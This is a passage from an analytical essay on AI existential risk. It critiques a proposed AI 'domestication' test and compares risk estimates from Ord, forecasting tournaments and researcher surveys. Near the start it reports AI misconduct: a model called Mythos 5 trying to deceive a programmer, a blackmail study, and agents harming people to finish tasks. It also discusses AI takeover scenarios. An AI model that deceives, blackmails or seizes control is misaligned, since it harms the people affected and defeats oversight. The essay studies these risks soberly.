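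Suppose the thresholds for use, control and self-preservation are 0.8 and the minimum for care is 0.3. An AI that scores 0.9 on the first three and 0.3 on care would pass, although it might treat others much as a farmer treats chickens. An AI that scores 0.9 on care but 0.1 on use and control would fail. The formula also omits the ability of an AI to justify its actions, which Bouneffouf and colleagues list as a core part of the test.

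They call the ability to manipulate, nurture and use weaker agents a potentially dangerous threshold, so they could reply that passing is meant as a warning. But they also write that an AI that passed would recognise the dangers of domesticating humans and avoid it, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum score for control. The test would be more useful if it didn't reward control. Testers could instead measure how much household performance the robot gives up to keep the toy working.

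### How far the evidence reaches

Nearly all of these experiments involve small differences in power. Mythos 5 tried to deceive one programmer, and the institute could turn it off. Bostrom's argument that a machine may behave well only while it is weak applies to all the good results.

The bad results are also less conclusive than they look. In the blackmail study and the July incident, treating people decently probably meant failing at the task. Greenblatt thinks that sparing humanity would take very little, so an AI could fail these tests badly and still care enough to do that. A better test of Christiano's claim would give an agent two ways to succeed, one that harms a stranger and a slightly slower one that doesn't. Researchers could then increase the delay until the agent chose the harmful one. If an agent would not accept even a one-second delay to protect someone, it would be hard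 to argue that it cared even slightly.

The replays support Greenblatt's worry that an AI might never act on a small motive to spare people. Mythos 5 could say that an attack would hurt a real person, but often didn't consider this while it was working. An AI that cares about people only when somebody asks is not much safer for those in its way than one that doesn't care.

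## How AI compares with other existential risks, and what the estimates are worth

Experiments on present systems can't measure how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, so anyone comparing it with nuclear war or pandemics has to rely on judgement. The best-known comparison is in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, where he estimated the chance that each danger would cause such a catastrophe within the next hundred years.

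| Danger | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
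| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| All dangers | 1 in 6 | 17% |

AI accounts for 60% of Ord's total, or 53% of the 19% that the rows add up to. The totals differ partly because of rounding and partly because two of these catastrophes could strike in the same century. The difference hardly matters, because Ord meant the figures to show only "the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*).

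The evidence for the estimates varies a lot from row to row. Humans have been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been about one in 500 million. At a risk of one in 10,000 per century, it would have been 82%. So the true risk from natural dangers can't be far higher than the estimates.

AI has no such record. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord explained his 10% estimate as roughly a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that they then fail to stay in charge of their future. Someone who now puts the first number at 95% but keeps the second would get 19%.

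Ord reassessed four of these risks in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024). He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because projected emissions were lower and scientists had ruled out some of the worst estimates of how strongly the climate responds to them. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of international tension and the prospect of a new arms race, while much of the funding for work on preventing nuclear war had disappeared. He found the picture mixed for pandemics and AI. He described the direction of these changes without giving new estimates, but even a tenfold rise in his earlier estimate for nuclear war would leave it at a tenth of his earlier estimate for AI.

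### The tournament

One person's table may reflect that person's temperament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to do better with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) and 80 experts on the dangers. They argued in teams for months, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same answers, but their estimates stayed far apart.

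| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 6% | 1% |

These figures cover only extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left, while Ord's also include futures in which many people survive without any power. If Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of AI takeovers would lead to extinction, Ord's 10% implies an extinction risk of around 2.5%, close to the experts' figure.

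Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Nuclear war is much more likely to kill a billion people than to kill everyone, and the superforecasters ranked it first for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, at 4% against 2.1% for AI. The experts still ranked AI first for such a catastrophe, at 12% against 8% for nuclear war.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why people disagreed. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. The median sceptic gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 20%. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by then.

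The two groups agreed almost exactly on the first of Ord's two factors. On the second, the sceptics must have thought that such an AI had roughly a one in 750 chance of causing a catastrophe this century, while the worried group thought it had nearly a one in four chance. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave about a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI, such as extinction or a collapse in population, and the worried group gave about 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would do serious harm.

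### Asking the researchers

Katja Grace leads the largest regular survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They worded the question about catastrophe in four ways.

| Outcome in the question | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
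| AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of AI is "extremely bad", for example extinction | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the third figure should be no higher than the first, but its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but an estimate that can double when the question gets narrower is clearly imprecise. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace treats the similarity of the four answers as a sign that the wording did not determine the result. That is fair if the aim is only to learn whether researchers think the risk is nearer 5% than 0.05%.

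Each of these questions covers other outcomes besides extinction. A researcher who expected humans to live on like well-kept pets could answer 50% to these questions and 0% in the tournament.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 15% of the people invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely to reply as others, a true share of one third would appear as one half in the results. Grace and colleagues found little sign of such a bias when they compared groups of researchers.

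AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, covers a later survey from 2024. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) reports that over half of those researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment, and that 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He points out that most respondents were academics with no company shares to promote. They answered before the recent proofs and security incidents, and he expects the numbers would be higher now.

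Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on the exact question. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience almost the same question before the discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, so they were not typical.

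A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats did not dominate the answers, though only about 4% of those invited responded. The finding is compatible with Grace's, because someone can think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

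Some researchers object to surveys that ask for such estimates. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in Grace's survey and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that the answers distract from more urgent problems. Grace replies that there should be at least one survey of whether researchers take the danger seriously.

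Being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting what it will do to society. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. Perhaps studying the arguments persuades people, or perhaps people who already find them silly don't bother to study them.

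Some individual researchers gave much higher estimates this autumn. Klainerman notes that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high". Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he isn't worried.

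Averaging these would be a mistake. If Marcus Williams thought regulation or a slowdown had an even chance of happening, his overall estimate could be anywhere from 35% to 70%, depending on how much he thought they would help. Paul Christiano's estimates show how much the choice of event matters, even when the questions sound alike. People often quote him as giving a 50% chance of "doom". In a 2023 post he gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity somehow irreversibly ruining its future in that time.

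### What the olympiad result implies

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but the tournament also included questions whose answers are now known. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, which was one of the worst misses. The experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's performance on several other tests.

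Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% still happen about once in 43 times, so this could have been bad luck if it were the only miss. But someone who had trusted the two groups equally and updated on the olympiad alone should now give the experts about 79% of the weight, because they gave the actual result 3.7 times as much probability. Weighting the extinction forecasts this way gives an AI risk of about 2.4%, most of the way from the superforecasters' figure to the experts'.

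That calculation assumes that whoever is right about mathematics is right about extinction, which is doubtful. When the organisers scored the resolved questions, they found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk. A possible reason is that sceptics, at least those in the adversarial collaboration, already expected powerful AI by 2100, so faster progress could hardly raise the first of Ord's factors. It could raise the second by leaving less time to make the machines safe, but a mathematics contest provides no evidence about AIs' goals or whether developers can control them.

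The result does show that a good general forecasting record doesn't automatically carry over to AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or so, where expecting little change often works well. The tournament could not pay anyone for being right about 2100, so for the long-range questions the organisers partly rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. This encourages care but may also encourage conventional answers.

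Newer panels suggest that the superforecasters have learned from their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI scientists, economists and forecasters every month. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. New models outpaced the near-term forecasts soon after the survey closed. The superforecasters were once more cautious than the experts about AI progress, but in the spring 2026 round, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected one major milestone in 2028, two years before the experts did. It would be worth asking both groups about extinction again.

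### Moods with decimal points

Steven Pinker calls the odds of extinction "moods with decimal points," objecting to where the numbers come from. A weather forecaster who says 30% can check whether it rained on about 30% of such days. Estimates of extinction from superintelligence can't be checked this way, because nobody has a record of past cases. Two people can read the same arguments and arrive at 0.1% and 80%, and no observation short of the event will show which of them was badly calibrated.

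The best evidence for Pinker comes from a survey of the public by the tournament's organisers. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. Others, who saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "one in so many", gave a median of one in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times lower. Most of these people probably had no number in mind before the survey.

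The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number still make a judgement, but hide it. A town that won't spend £1 million on a barrier to prevent a £20 million flood is acting as if the flood has less than a 5% chance of happening, even if the council never states a probability. Governments likewise have to decide whether to restrict AI, and doing nothing is also a decision. Stating a probability at least lets others see the judgement, criticise it and notice when it changes.

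This reply is right, but it justifies less precision than people often use. To make a decision, people usually need to know only whether the risk is above or below some threshold, and they can judge that without knowing whether it is 4% or 9%. Respondents to a 2026 survey of American national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology had to think this way. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the institute reports that 61% thought the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI was at or above the threshold they would use to decide whether to keep pushing for American leadership in AI.

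Pinker can also fairly object that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. If a policy is justified only when the risk is above 1%, an honest range of 0.1% to 50% doesn't settle whether to adopt it, and writing "5%" conceals this. People who use these estimates should give the range, the exact event and the date, and show whether their advice changes anywhere within the range.

### Whether the ranking survives

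The risk from AI is three times that from the next-largest specific danger in Ord's table and in the estimates of the tournament's experts, and five times in those of its superforecasters. Those gaps are small compared with the disagreement about AI itself, as estimates of the chance that it causes extinction range from 0.38% to about 80%.

Suppose everyone has overestimated the risk from AI tenfold, but no other risk. AI would then lose first place in all three lists. In Ord's table it would fall to 1%, behind engineered pandemics but still ten times the figure for nuclear war or climate change, and his total would fall from one in six to about one in ten. Among the experts, AI would fall to 0.3%, behind both pandemics and nuclear war. Among the superforecasters, it would fall to 0.038%, about half the figure for nuclear war.

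But the same people may be too gloomy about everything. Someone who overestimates every danger tenfold will still rank them correctly, so a critic of the ranking has to argue that people exaggerate AI in particular. Pinker and the other sceptics do argue this, and AI is the only danger in the table that depends on a technology nobody has built yet.

The ranking also depends on the dangers being separate, and they aren't. Suppose engineered pandemics carried a 1% risk without AI's help and 3.3% with it, and AI carried a further 10% by itself. Preventing dangerous AI would remove 12.3 percentage points of risk, and preventing anyone from engineering viruses would remove 3.3. These reductions add up to 15.6 points, more than the total risk of 13.3, because either measure would remove the 2.3 points that require both AI and an engineered virus.

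If AI's own 10% then falls tenfold to 1%, AI and engineered viruses tie at 3.3% when the shared 2.3 points are counted under both. If those points are counted under only one, that risk comes first. Ord's estimate for AI has a smaller version of this problem. It covers "unaligned" AI, and it isn't obvious whether that includes a dictator who uses perfectly obedient AI to rule forever.

People who work on security already treat AI largely as something that makes other dangers worse. In IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 72% of respondents put misuse of AI by adversaries among the three greatest threats to the United States. AI also adds to the risks from cyberattack and nuclear war. Ord calls something a "risk factor" if it raises other existential risks, as a war between great powers would. AI is both a risk factor and a danger in its own right.

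A more useful comparison would be how much the same effort on each danger would reduce the total risk. This avoids assigning each danger a share of that risk, but it requires estimates of how well the efforts would work, and those are even harder to test.

### If every century is dangerous

Thorstad argues that a higher existential risk can make reducing that risk less valuable, although people often conclude the reverse. If humanity faces the same high risk in every century, it probably won't last long even if it survives this one, so it gains less by surviving.

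If the risk per century is *r*, the expected number of centuries that humanity survives is (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is five when *r* is one in six and 99 when it is 1%. Removing this century's risk adds one century in either case. Reducing it by one percentage point adds 0.01/*r* centuries, which is 100 years when *r* is 1% but only six years when it is one in six.

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in each century after that. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about 10,000 more centuries, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds about 10,000 years to its expected future. Ord thinks humanity is in such a period. That period could end, for example, if a safe superintelligence nearly eliminated many other risks, as Bostrom expects it would.

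Thorstad doubts that later centuries would be so much safer. People who survived the arrival of superintelligence might still build dangerous things afterwards, and the calculation only works if the risk falls very far and stays low for a very long time. So anyone who argues from the distant future that reducing the risk from AI is worth vastly more than other good causes has to show that surviving AI would make humanity safe. Those who care mainly about people alive today don't need to show this, because with eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average.
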